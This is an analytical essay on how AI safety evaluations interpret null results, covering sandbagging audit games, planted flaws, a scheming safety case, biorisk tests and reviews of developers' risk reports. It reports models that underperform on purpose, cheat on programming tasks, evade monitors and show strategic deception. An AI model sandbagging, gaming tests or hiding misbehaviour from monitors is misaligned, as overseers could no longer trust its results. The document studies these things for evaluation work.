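*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by AISI and the research organisation FAR.AI, in which one team trained five models. Two of them scored below their real ability on some tests, and the other three were benign. The two underperforming models worked normally when the prompt contained a password, so the team could prove that the ability was there. The rules required the password to raise scores by at least ten percentage points, which is statistically significant on 100 questions. The benign models could have odd habits but could not lose more than five points on any test.

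A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to find the underperforming models. It flagged all three benign models and only one of the two underperforming ones. The one model it cleared had a hidden ability, so being cleared by this procedure would have been no reassurance. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two of the five correctly.

False alarms can be common even when nobody is trying to cause them. In one experiment in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read 50 answers from an ordinary Llama model with nothing planted in it. When the prompt forbade the model to deny having goals, the auditor concluded that there was no hidden quirk only 8% of the time. Under two other prompts, it reached that conclusion about half the time. With a false alarm rate of 92%, a null result would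 be evidence of safety only if the auditor caught more than 92% of flawed models. Most of the false alarms were vague, such as a supposed goal of keeping users engaged, and a careful reader might discount them. But that reader would then be part of the procedure, so the controls would have to include the reader's judgments.

### Is a planted flaw easier to find than a natural one?

The main objection to these exercises is that planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones. Researchers usually plant a flaw by training a model on a narrow set of examples. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this changes a small, readable part of the model, while an accidental flaw may be spread more thinly. If so, an audit could find nine in ten planted flaws and still miss most accidental ones.

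The models' training method affects how often the AuditBench agent succeeds. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

Planting a flaw can also make it harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 published models, each trained to follow a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The training had damaged the models. They scored 14% below the original model on a conversation benchmark, and a judge could often tell their written reasoning from the original's. Wang and colleagues then planted the same rules by a different method, which did less damage. The logit lens, an interpretability tool that shows which words a model favours partway through its computation, improved most at revealing the rule in the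 models whose general abilities had recovered most. In another 19 models, the tool was also more successful when the model had more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). These are only correlations, but they suggest that a badly made control can make a tool seem less sensitive than it is, as well as more sensitive.

The objection can be put into numbers. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a natural flaw would be invisible to an audit that found nine planted flaws in ten. A dangerous model then passes with probability

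0.20 + 0.80 × 1/6 = 0.33

so the null result is worth 3 to 1 instead of 6 to 1, and the probability of danger falls from 20% to 7.7%. More planted flaws of the same kind would not raise the ratio above 5. Nobody knows whether 20% is the right figure, but evaluators who leave it out are assuming that it is zero.

Defenders of planted flaws can reply that the objection weakens the evidence only when the detection rate is high. If planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones, an audit that misses half of the planted flaws will probably miss more than half of the natural ones, so a low detection rate is still a useful warning.

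Researchers can also make better controls. Wang and colleagues check that a model shows the flaw when it should and not otherwise, that it has kept its knowledge and conversational ability, and that it does not stand out on unrelated tasks. They also suggest blending the trained model with the original:

blended weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

A smaller q restores more of the original model's abilities but weakens the planted flaw, so researchers have to look for a value that keeps enough of both. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many ways, because nobody knows which best resembles a future model with a natural flaw. For a safety claim, it would be prudent to use the detection rate for the group of models whose flaws are hardest to detect.

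Evaluators can avoid the problem of artificial training by testing on real failures. Anthropic tested its safeguards on the transcripts of three incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems. The cyberattack filters it uses for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the filters in its coding product would have blocked two. The monitors that missed the Mythos 5 incident caught the other two. Three cases are very few, and Anthropic developed some of its monitoring after it knew about the incidents. Evaluators can also use only failures that somebody has already found, and these may be unusually easy to find.

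### Checking a low score on a test of ability

An auditing game tests whether auditors can find a bad tendency. For a dangerous ability, evaluators need to show that a low score is close to the best the model can do. One way is to fine-tune the model on a few correct solutions and test it again. If the score jumps, the first test underestimated the model's ability.

A score that stays low after fine-tuning is informative only if fine-tuning would have brought out an ability that was there. Taylor and colleagues could check this because they could use the password to see what their models could really do. Training on a single correct answer from the same test restored full performance in every underperforming model, but training on answers from other tests did not reliably do so. These results come from questions with clear right answers, and they caution that abilities locked behind a password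 may be unusually easy to restore. Fine-tuning also requires correct solutions to train on. In the game, these came from a stronger model, but evaluators of the most capable model may have to pay human experts to write them.

Evaluators can test a version of the model trained not to refuse, which removes refusal as a reason for a low score. They should count how often this version still refuses and check that it does as well as the original on harmless tasks, since extra training can damage a model. Taylor and colleagues found that training against refusals did not restore the locked abilities, so a model that attempts every task can still score too low.

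A human baseline, in which skilled people attempt the tasks with the same tools and instructions as the model, can show that the tasks are solvable and that the scoring program accepts correct answers. A person trying OSWorld's broken Chrome tasks would soon have noticed the problem. But people do not run out of tokens or misread the format of a prompt, so their success does not show that the set-up let the model perform at its best. A related design, the uplift trial, compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Anthropic included one on virology in its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, along with examples of the model falling short of the company's own researchers.

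Evaluators also have to read transcripts to confirm that the runs were valid, meaning that the model received the task, had working tools, and made a real attempt. They can read every transcript if there are 50 runs, but if there are thousands, they can read a random sample and use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on the share of invalid runs. If 60 randomly chosen transcripts are all valid, that share is probably below 5%. The sample should come from the runs in which the model failed, since the null result depends on them.

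### Rules written before the results

Evaluators can explain away a failed control as easily as any other unwelcome result, for example by deciding afterwards that the planted flaw was unrealistic. They can prevent this by writing down beforehand what makes a control valid and how often the audit has to find the planted flaw. In the game run by AISI and FAR.AI, the auditors won only if they gave every underperforming model at least a 90% chance of underperforming, gave no benign model more than a 50% chance, and supported each accusation with evidence that a referee rated at least 4 out of 7 for clarity. LIGO and Virgo had agreed to submit their paper to the journal unchanged if the envelope was empty.

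Kaur recommends that developers register in advance which harms they will test for, how rare a harm they want to detect, how they will choose the prompts, and what result would change their decision. They could add rules for single runs, such as how many crashes make an evaluation void and when to repeat an attempt. These rules should apply whether or not the model did the dangerous thing. At Sobral, the observers recorded the bad focus before anyone had measured a star, but no rule required them to. Developers do find errors that such rules could address. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had found errors in its training, monitoring and evaluation processes while developing Mythos Preview.

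Evaluators can also work out that a test is too weak before they run it. Lowering the probability of danger from 20% to 1% requires a ratio of about 25, and a control found in 9 of 10 trials supports a ratio of only 6, so one null result would not be enough. By the same averaging, and with no false alarms, the evaluators would have to find 23 out of 23 planted flaws to reach the required ratio.

### A second team with different faults

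A team that repeats its own test will usually make the same mistakes again. For Kaur, an independent repetition means running the procedure again from the start, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over from the first run. A test by a different organisation using its own methods is more independent still. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used AISI's own simulated research tasks to test four models for sabotage, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A bug in Anthropic's software for testing the same models would not have affected AISI's results.

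Suppose two teams have each found nine of ten planted flaws, each audit has a 20% chance of being blind to natural flaws, and both audits find nothing in a new model. If the audits would be blind for unrelated reasons, these two results are 9 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one, and the probability of danger falls from 20% to 2.7%. If they would be blind to the same flaws, the results are only 4.5 times as likely from a safe model, and the probability falls to 5.3%.

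Separate organisations can share a weakness without noticing it. Sheshadri and colleagues and the AISI team worked on different problems, but both planted their flaws in Llama 3.3 70B. An auditing method that happened to suit this model could do well in both exercises and fail on other models. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their 14 behaviours in Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B as well, so a second team could start with a different model.

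## Have published null results supported the safety claims built on them?

Outside reviewers have examined whether the tests behind several published safety claims would have found the danger. In one of the most explicit of these claims, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. They presented this as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Their safety case covered use inside the company, where a scheming model might sabotage code, research or decisions.

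### Two abilities a scheming model would need

The argument is that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them. The first is the stealth of the most skilled humans. The second is basic situational awareness, the ability to work out and use facts about its own deployment.

Phuong and colleagues supported the second step with five stealth tests and eleven situational awareness tests, and the model did poorly on them overall. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes some of these tests. In one stealth test, the model handles customer support requests and can work faster by breaking the rules, but it loses points if an occasional check catches it. In one situational awareness test, a settings file limits how much the model can write at a time. The task needs a longer answer, so the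 model has to notice the limit and edit the file.

The argument seems to have a safety margin because it needs the model to lack only one of the two abilities, but weak elicitation could hide both at once and shrink that margin. Suppose each claim of inability has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the two errors are unrelated, both claims are wrong 4% of the time. If a shared fault such as weak elicitation accounts for half of each 20%, both are wrong about 11% of the time.

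Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each worked on it for about a day a week over three months. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of people defending their own work. They had little contact with Google DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it only as research. They held it to the stricter standard, the one for a deployment decision.

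### Eleven tests of about three abilities

In nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness, the model has to realise that it cannot finish its task without changing a configuration file. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. Barrett and colleagues therefore count the eleven as about three distinct tests. A model could also fail them for reasons largely unrelated to situational awareness, such as giving up early or using tools badly. Most of the tests last a single session, so they don't measure what a model with memory might learn about its situation over many sessions.

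The reviewers found the best evidence in two of the five stealth tests, which ask the model to cover its tracks and to get forbidden content past an automatic monitor. Poor results on these tests are what one would expect from a model with little ability to act stealthily. In another test, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56% of the time without being detected, which if anything counts slightly against the safety claim.

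The reviewers graded the evidence in words, on a scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation:

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It does not reliably show top human-level stealth on these tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the stealth that would matter in real deployment | Weak |
| It does not reliably show the behaviour that the situational-awareness tests measure | Moderate |
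| It lacks the situational awareness that would matter in real deployment | Weak |

The safety case depends on the wider claims, which assume that the tasks cover the ways stealth and awareness could appear in real deployment. The tests mainly examined the model by itself, whereas a deployed agent also has tools, a memory and instructions that may give it much of the information it would otherwise have to work out. Deployment could therefore supply some of the awareness that the model lacks.

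Barrett and colleagues weighed each claim using the logic of a likelihood ratio, but chose not to publish any ratios because they considered the necessary probabilities highly subjective and the tests overlapped. More precise arithmetic also would not settle the main disagreements, which were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to deployment.

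The overlap alone could greatly change the answer. Suppose that each failed test favours inability by 1.5 to 1. Eleven independent failures would then favour it by about 87 to 1, but three would favour it by only 3.4 to 1. A single published figure would have hidden the choice of how many failures to count as independent. The reviewers could have given a range, with the assumptions behind each end. They found the exercise useful for making them look at the evidence from different angles, but not for its outputs.

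The reviewers also disputed the first step of the argument, that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release sent millions of unintended orders to the market in 45 minutes. Neither event required anyone to hide anything. Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion that the reviewers themselves set as the financial threshold for severe harm, which makes it a weaker example. Both events were accidents, so they do not show that a scheming model would succeed. But they make it plausible that a model would have to get only one bad change past the people checking its work, which takes less skill than deceiving them for months.

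Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind had anticipated much of this. They acknowledged that their tests might be too hard or too specific, that better software might bring out more of a model's ability, that a model might deliberately underperform, and that they had few human results for comparison. They still expected the safety case to hold in the near future. In November 2025 the company described this way of assessing scheming as exploratory and did not tie it to explicit criteria for acceptable risk. It reported that the newer Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven situational-awareness tests and one of four stealth tests.

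Yet the company relied on these results in the same report. Outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google DeepMind replied that severe harm was very unlikely, because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. It was therefore using the null results to answer evidence of a deceptive tendency. That answer depends on the wide claims, which Barrett and colleagues found only weakly supported for the previous model.

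Google DeepMind tracks a level for stealth and situational awareness in the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the level's definition vague and says it is unclear which evaluations would show that a model had reached it.

### Thirteen attacks that Gemini 3 Pro could not complete

Google DeepMind's hacking tests of Gemini 3 Pro produced a null result that supports the company's claim much better. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges from an older set, up from six for Gemini 2.5 models. Each of these challenges tested one skill, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. The company expected the older set to become too easy, so it had also commissioned 13 new challenges, each simulating a whole attack in several stages. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them.

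The 11 successes are a useful positive control because they show that the model could use its tools, was willing to attempt hacking tasks, and got credit when it succeeded. A general refusal or a broken scoring program would probably have affected both sets. Success on the older challenges doesn't prove that each new simulated network worked, but it makes it much less likely that the whole run was invalid. Google DeepMind also had experts read the transcripts of two challenges that the model had solved by unintended shortcuts. The experts judged that it could probably have solved them properly, so the company cautiously counted both as successes.

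The company made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The new set would therefore have had at least 130 attempts in total. If the attempts were independent and had the same success rate, no successes in 130 would put an upper limit of 2.3% on that rate. For a single challenge with only 10 attempts, the limit would be 26%, so the result is much stronger for the set than for any one challenge.

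This is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not reliably carry out such attacks by itself with the budget it had. The budget matters because AISI later found that models released around that time could make use of far more tokens than testers usually allowed. Google DeepMind called the results preliminary.

It also concluded more broadly that the model had not reached the level at which its help with high-impact cyberattacks would add severe harm. The null result supports this less directly, because a model can save attackers time and money without finishing an attack alone. Outside testers found that the model was faster than people at some well-defined tasks. The company's experts therefore had to judge how much this would help attackers, and the company kept its safeguards as a precaution.

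### When models began to pass the biology tests

For several years, developers could argue that a model that could not pass a biology quiz was unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR says that companies implicitly relied on low scores to justify safety claims.

It was reasonable to infer that models added little biological risk while their test scores were low. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) explain that poor performance is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but good performance is highly ambiguous. The tests mostly measure knowledge that a weapon-maker would need, so a model that lacks it can't offer much help. But that knowledge is not enough to make a weapon,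 so a model that has it may or may not be dangerous.

The tests also differ in quality. Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test the most informative of the three most common public tests. Its questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories, often with images, and experts with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas. LAB-Bench tests general skills in biological research. In one part, models must find errors inserted into published laboratory procedures, although a real attacker could look up the correct procedure. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy is closer to a textbook quiz. By June 2025, models had come close to the maximum score on the last two.

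Once models passed the tests, companies could no longer cite the earlier null results, but they continued to report that some models were below the danger level. Stein-Perlman (2025) argued in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* that companies usually did not explain why their results indicated safety.

| Model | The company's claim | Published results | What Stein-Perlman found missing |
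|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | Close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but not there yet | Near the ceiling on one of four tests, and level with experts or well above them on the others | Why these scores did not show a dangerous ability |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Did not consistently or completely help with the key stages | Scores on six multiple-choice tests | A comparison with human experts, and the score that would change the conclusion |
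| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | Below the level that required stronger safeguards | Many scores, with thresholds that Anthropic mostly left unexplained | Which tests had decided the matter |

The criticism is strongest for o3, because its results were not null. OpenAI may have had good reasons to think that expert-level answers would not enable a novice to make a weapon. But the conclusion depended on those reasons, which readers could not assess.

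Stein-Perlman also gave examples of poor elicitation from other areas. Meta reported 5% on one set of hacking tests, and other researchers reached 100% with a better set-up. Google DeepMind changed its score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it allowed for several attempts. Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, where METR had obtained 0.51, though Anthropic warned that the two scores were not directly comparable. Stein-Perlman chose these cases because they were bad, so they do not show how common the problem is.

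Meta's conclusion happened to be right. According to Stein-Perlman, its model did not have dangerous hacking abilities even with the better set-up. But Meta's test missed 95 points out of 100, so it could not have established that.

Ho and Berg found a possible flaw of a different kind in Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, which measured how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25%, and the threshold for significant additional risk appeared to be five times that, or 125%. If scores could not exceed 100%, they could not have reached the threshold, however much the model helped. Ho and Berg acknowledge that the scale may have gone higher, but Anthropic did not publish the range.

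Companies have a reason to withhold some details, since a full description of a weapons test could help someone make a weapon. Ho and Berg accept this but doubt that it explains every omission. Revealing the range of a score, for example, would pose little danger.

High scores can also exaggerate the danger. Sceptics point out that making a weapon takes manual skill and access to a laboratory, which written tests don't measure. Similarly, one reader replied to Stein-Perlman that very high thresholds were defensible because real projects require long-term memory and continuous learning, and the tests did not. This is a fair reason for a high threshold, but the company has to state it before anyone can check whether it still applies to the next model.

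Ho and Berg concluded that the tests neither provided strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons nor ruled it out. They also found that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk, so there was no result to interpret for their models.

### More reasons, fewer null results

Newer reports explain more. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind wrote that the knowledge measured by multiple-choice tests is necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. It also had experts play through attack scenarios stage by stage and compare the model's help with what they could find on the internet. They found that the model mostly saved time and gave too little detail for people with low or medium resources to act on.

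Google DeepMind also considered preliminary results from a randomised trial in a real laboratory, in which novices worked either with language models or with the internet alone. Because the trial included manual work, it addresses part of the sceptics' objection. The company counted the results among its evidence of no dangerous uplift, but it gave no figures, and the trial used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

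Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) states a threshold for each automated test of biological ability. The company distinguishes between helping people with basic training to make known weapons and replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. It no longer claims that its strongest models lack the first ability. Its remaining claim of inability is that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace the experts, and the automated tests offer little support for it:

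| Test | Level that Anthropic considers notable | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' safety screening | All criteria met for 10 of 10 viruses | 1 of 10 |
| Designing and modelling RNA sequences | Better than 75% of the human participants | Reached |
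| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | Better than a specialised protein model | Reached |

Only the DNA test gave a low result, and Anthropic does not trust it. The scoring can reject designs that might work and accept some that would not. The company plans to drop the test.

The claim therefore depends mainly on reports from people who worked with the model. They said it rarely had new ideas, accepted weak plans until someone challenged them, sometimes misrepresented published findings, and gave confident figures that turned out to be guesses. These weaknesses bear directly on the claim because a team would still need an expert to catch such errors. No expert has yet rated one of Anthropic's models as equal to a world-leading specialist. The link between the observations and the conclusion is much clearer than it was for Sonnet 4.

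The conclusion is still not secure. Of the three chemistry experts who rated the model, two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist and one gave it zero. If one expert in four could get world-class help from the model, a panel of three would include no such expert 42% of the time. The experts also used an earlier version without safeguards, which sometimes refused or underperformed and may have had worse judgment than the final model. Anthropic says this modestly reduces its confidence.

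Another exercise suggests the opposite. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled in using language models, planned how to protect a crop against an engineered disease. Two of the teams had specialists in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and one team of generalists beat a specialist team on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The model closed much of the gap between generalists and specialists, but it did not fully replace the specialists, who spotted technical problems it missed.

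Anthropic's conclusion is plausible, but it is an expert judgment about remaining weaknesses, made after most of the automated tests had stopped giving reassuring results. Anthropic had already called the same conclusion for the earlier Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

### A conclusion that needed outside evidence

In its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy, and METR judged the four main supporting claims separately in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

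| Anthropic's claim | METR's view | METR's view of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Its current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals | Agrees | Sufficient |
| Its assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Agrees | Sufficient |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Uncertain | Significant problems |
| The model's limited abilities, together with safeguards, make ambitious harm very difficult | Agrees | Significant problems |

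METR accepted that Anthropic had looked for dangerous goals and found none, but doubted that Anthropic would have found them if they existed. The assessment relied on artificial scenarios that the model might have recognised as tests, and it had missed some minor misbehaviour that turned up elsewhere. METR had also seen Opus 4.6 cheat in 19 runs of METR's software tasks and Opus 4.5 in five, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. Cheating on a programming task is very different from plotting a catastrophe, but each known problem that an assessment misses is a reason to lower the estimate of its sensitivity.

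Anthropic's evidence that the model lacked dangerous abilities was also weak. It relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had originally said that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR could not tell whether they had misunderstood the question at first or felt pressure to change their answers, and it did not think that so small a survey would reliably catch a dangerous new ability.

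Despite these objections, METR agreed with the overall conclusion. It had its own measurements of the model's abilities, and weeks of public use of Opus 4.6 had revealed no major incidents or dramatic new abilities. METR wrote that it would have been less confident without this experience.

The absence of incidents is also a null result, but it has different weaknesses from Anthropic's tests. Many people were using the model for real work, so common misbehaviour or a surprising skill had many chances to appear. Quiet sabotage would be harder to notice. Anthropic took until August to discover an incident of its own from January, so a few weeks without a known incident should count for less when the harm might leave few traces.

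Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR and revised its report, after which METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. In its answers, Anthropic also revealed that a test of how well the model could hide a suspicious side task had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undiscovered errors.

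In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic claim, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. It criticised the staff survey again and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in the original report alone. It agreed only because its own later tests, and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field, suggested that the model was not capable of such automation.

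METR agreed with both reports' conclusions but thought Anthropic's evidence did not fully support them. Outside evidence provided the missing support for Opus 4.6, but such evidence is getting harder to obtain. When METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, it estimated that the model could complete half of the tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, with a range from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. That range is too wide to show much about what the model cannot do. In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. Anthropic was also less confident than before in its assessment of automated research, partly because models had reached the top of its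 most concrete tests.

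## How should an inconclusive evaluation be reported and acted on?

METR gave its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview as a range, so readers could see how little the measurement ruled out. When a search finds nothing, developers often report it in a single sentence, such as "we found no evidence of dangerous capabilities", and readers can't tell from that how strong the test was.

### Wording a null result

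| Wording | When it is accurate | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "No evidence of danger" | After any search that found nothing, and even if nobody searched | Nothing, without further details |
| "Not tested" | Nobody ran the test, or it gave no usable data | Nothing, so earlier estimates stand |
| "Tested, with sensitivity unknown" | The test ran and found nothing, but nobody knows how often it would find the danger | The model may be safer than they thought, by an unknown amount |
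| "Rate below this bound" | A known number of independent trials gave no harmful result | A rate above the bound would probably have shown up in this test |

A report may need both of the last two, since a bound on the harm rate for one set of prompts does not show whether a better attack would have worked.

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), a paper on how online platforms remove harmful posts, recommends sorting results into "finding", "no finding" and "uninformative", mainly to prevent evaluators from reporting an uninformative result as "no finding". It also recommends that evaluators set the boundaries between these categories before extracting the data, so that they cannot choose them to suit the result.

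Evaluators should also report how often they could not reach a judgment. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) recommends reporting both the evaluator's accuracy on cases where it had enough evidence and the share of all planned cases in which it gave a correct, usable answer. If an evaluator can judge only 60 of 100 planned cases and gets 57 right, the first figure is 95% and the second is 57%. The unjudged cases may also be mostly rare ones, which should concern a safety evaluator most.

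OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) has a sentence that would benefit from rewriting. ChatGPT agent is a product that can browse the web and run programs, and in one test it had to break into the simulated network of a small online shop. OpenAI wrote, "No model is able to solve the scenario unaided or with hints." The numbers elsewhere in the card allow a more exact version:

> ChatGPT agent did not complete this attack in 30 attempts without help or in 30 attempts with hints. If the attempts were independent, its success rate with our tools and budget was below about 10% in each setting. It usually succeeded when we gave it part of the solution, so the network and the scoring worked. Better tools might have let it succeed without that help.

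OpenAI says in the card that its results are probably lower bounds on ability, but someone who read only the original sentence would not know that. OpenAI also tested whether the agent would share sensitive data by mistake, and reports "8 / 8 tests passed". Eight passes in eight tests are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%.

A newer announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), compares two models on a test that tempts them to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Sol serves as a positive control, and if Astra had shared its rate, even ten independent tests would almost certainly have included an attempt. But the announcement does not give the number of tests. At 95% confidence, no attempts in ten tests would rule out only rates above 26%, while none in 300 would rule out rates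 above 1%.

OpenAI handled a disrupted test better. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent on ten questions from each of two private test sets when the agent's behaviour apparently changed. It began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of searching and running code, and it scored below the older o3. OpenAI described the problem in its system card. Without that explanation, the scores would have made the agent appear to have less knowledge of dangerous biology than o3.

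### Kaur's reporting template

Kaur proposes a form that developers would complete for each model and each category of harm before using a null result in a safety case. These are its main fields:

| Field | Error it helps prevent |
|---|---|
| Harm category and threat model | Using a test of one danger as reassurance about another |
| Elicitation procedure and unit of trial | Counting a hundred messages in one attack as a hundred trials |
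| Exact numbers of trials and harmful results, in the same unit | Comparing a count of prompts with a count of responses |
| Responses per prompt, and how strongly they are correlated | Treating near-copies as independent evidence |
| Upper confidence bound | Reading "none found" as a rate of zero |
| Smallest effect worth detecting, fixed beforehand, and the power to detect it | Picking an effect afterwards that the test happened to be large enough to find |
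| Required strength of evidence, with the costs and prior odds behind it | Lowering the standard to fit the result |
| Elicitation rates for dangerous and acceptable models | Taking comfort from a failed attack that works equally well on both |
| Distance from real requests, and results on reworded prompts and new attacks | Assuming that good behaviour on familiar prompts carries over |
| Claim that the result supports | Claiming more than the test could show |
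| Whether the harm may be too rare to test for | Enlarging a test that cannot succeed |

In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact count of harmful results and an exact number of trials. None of the documents explained how much the trials depended on one another.

Kaur writes that the form needs only data that a laboratory already has. This is too optimistic about the elicitation rates, which developers would have to measure on control models. Developers who lack these rates should write "unknown" in those fields, so readers can see that the sensitivity is missing.

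The template also has no fields for how many runs crashed, which saved version of the model the evaluators tested, or whether the model seemed to recognise the test. Any of these can make a failed test look like a null result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), another reporting scheme, usefully adds guidance on which interpretations of a result are valid and a record of unresolved disputes about what it means.

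Reports also need updating when the tests change. Less than three weeks after publishing the card for GPT-6 Astra, the released version of Astra, OpenAI (2026) added a note saying it had updated some of the alignment tests and put the new results in an appendix.

### How strong the evidence has to be

Evidence that is strong enough for a cheap, reversible decision may be too weak for a dangerous one. Kaur derives the required strength from the costs of two mistakes, releasing a dangerous model and needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Let L be the first cost divided by the second. Releasing the model is the better choice if its expected cost is no higher than that of waiting:

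P(dangerous) × cost of unsafe release ≤ P(acceptable) × cost of needless delay

Both probabilities are those after the test. Rearranging gives

odds of danger after the test ≤ 1/L

These odds equal the prior odds multiplied by Λ, which is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. The developer should therefore release the model only if

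Λ ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds of danger)

Λ is the inverse of the likelihood ratio in favour of safety, so that ratio has to be at least L times the prior odds of danger. If danger and safety are equally likely beforehand and an unsafe release would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, Λ has to be 0.01 or less. A null result must then be at least 100 times as likely from an acceptable model as from a dangerous one. If the prior probability of danger is instead 20%, the odds are 0.25 and the required ratio is 25.

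Kaur converts the ratio of 100 into a number of prompts, counting a model as acceptable if its harm rate is half that of a dangerous one. Evaluators would need 915 prompts with no harmful response if a dangerous model's harm rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

For a failed test, Λ is 1, so the rule depends only on the prior and the losses. The developer should release the model only if the probability of danger was below 1/(L + 1) before the test. The table starts from a 20% probability of danger and compares a failed test with a null result that favours safety by 10 to 1.

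| L | Highest acceptable probability of danger | Ratio needed | After a failed test | After a 10-to-1 null result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 0.75 | Release | Release |
| 30 | 3.2% | 7.5 | Wait | Release |
| 100 | 1.0% | 25 | Wait | Wait |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 250 | Wait | Wait |

When L is 30, a developer who mistakes a failed test for a null result will release the model believing it has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous, when the chance is actually 20%. In the other rows, a null result from this test would not change the decision, which the developer could have worked out before running it.

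People who agree on all the test data can still disagree about L. A developer loses sales during a delay, but other people would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe, so the developer may set L lower than the public would. A regulator who accepts the developer's decision also accepts that value of L, perhaps without knowing what it is.

The formula leaves out a third option, releasing the model with safeguards. Suppose that the probability of danger is 20%, L is 100 and a needless delay causes a loss of one unit. The expected loss is then 0.8 units from waiting and 20 from releasing without safeguards. If safeguards stop 99% of the harm and cause legitimate users a loss of 0.1 units, the expected loss from release falls to 0.3, and releasing is better than waiting. If they stop only 90% of the harm, it is 2.1, and waiting is better. With this option, the developer has to show that the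 safeguards work instead of showing that the model lacks the ability, which requires another test with its own sensitivity. Developers who publish a model's weights cannot rely on this option, because users can remove the safeguards.

### What developers did when they could not rule out a danger

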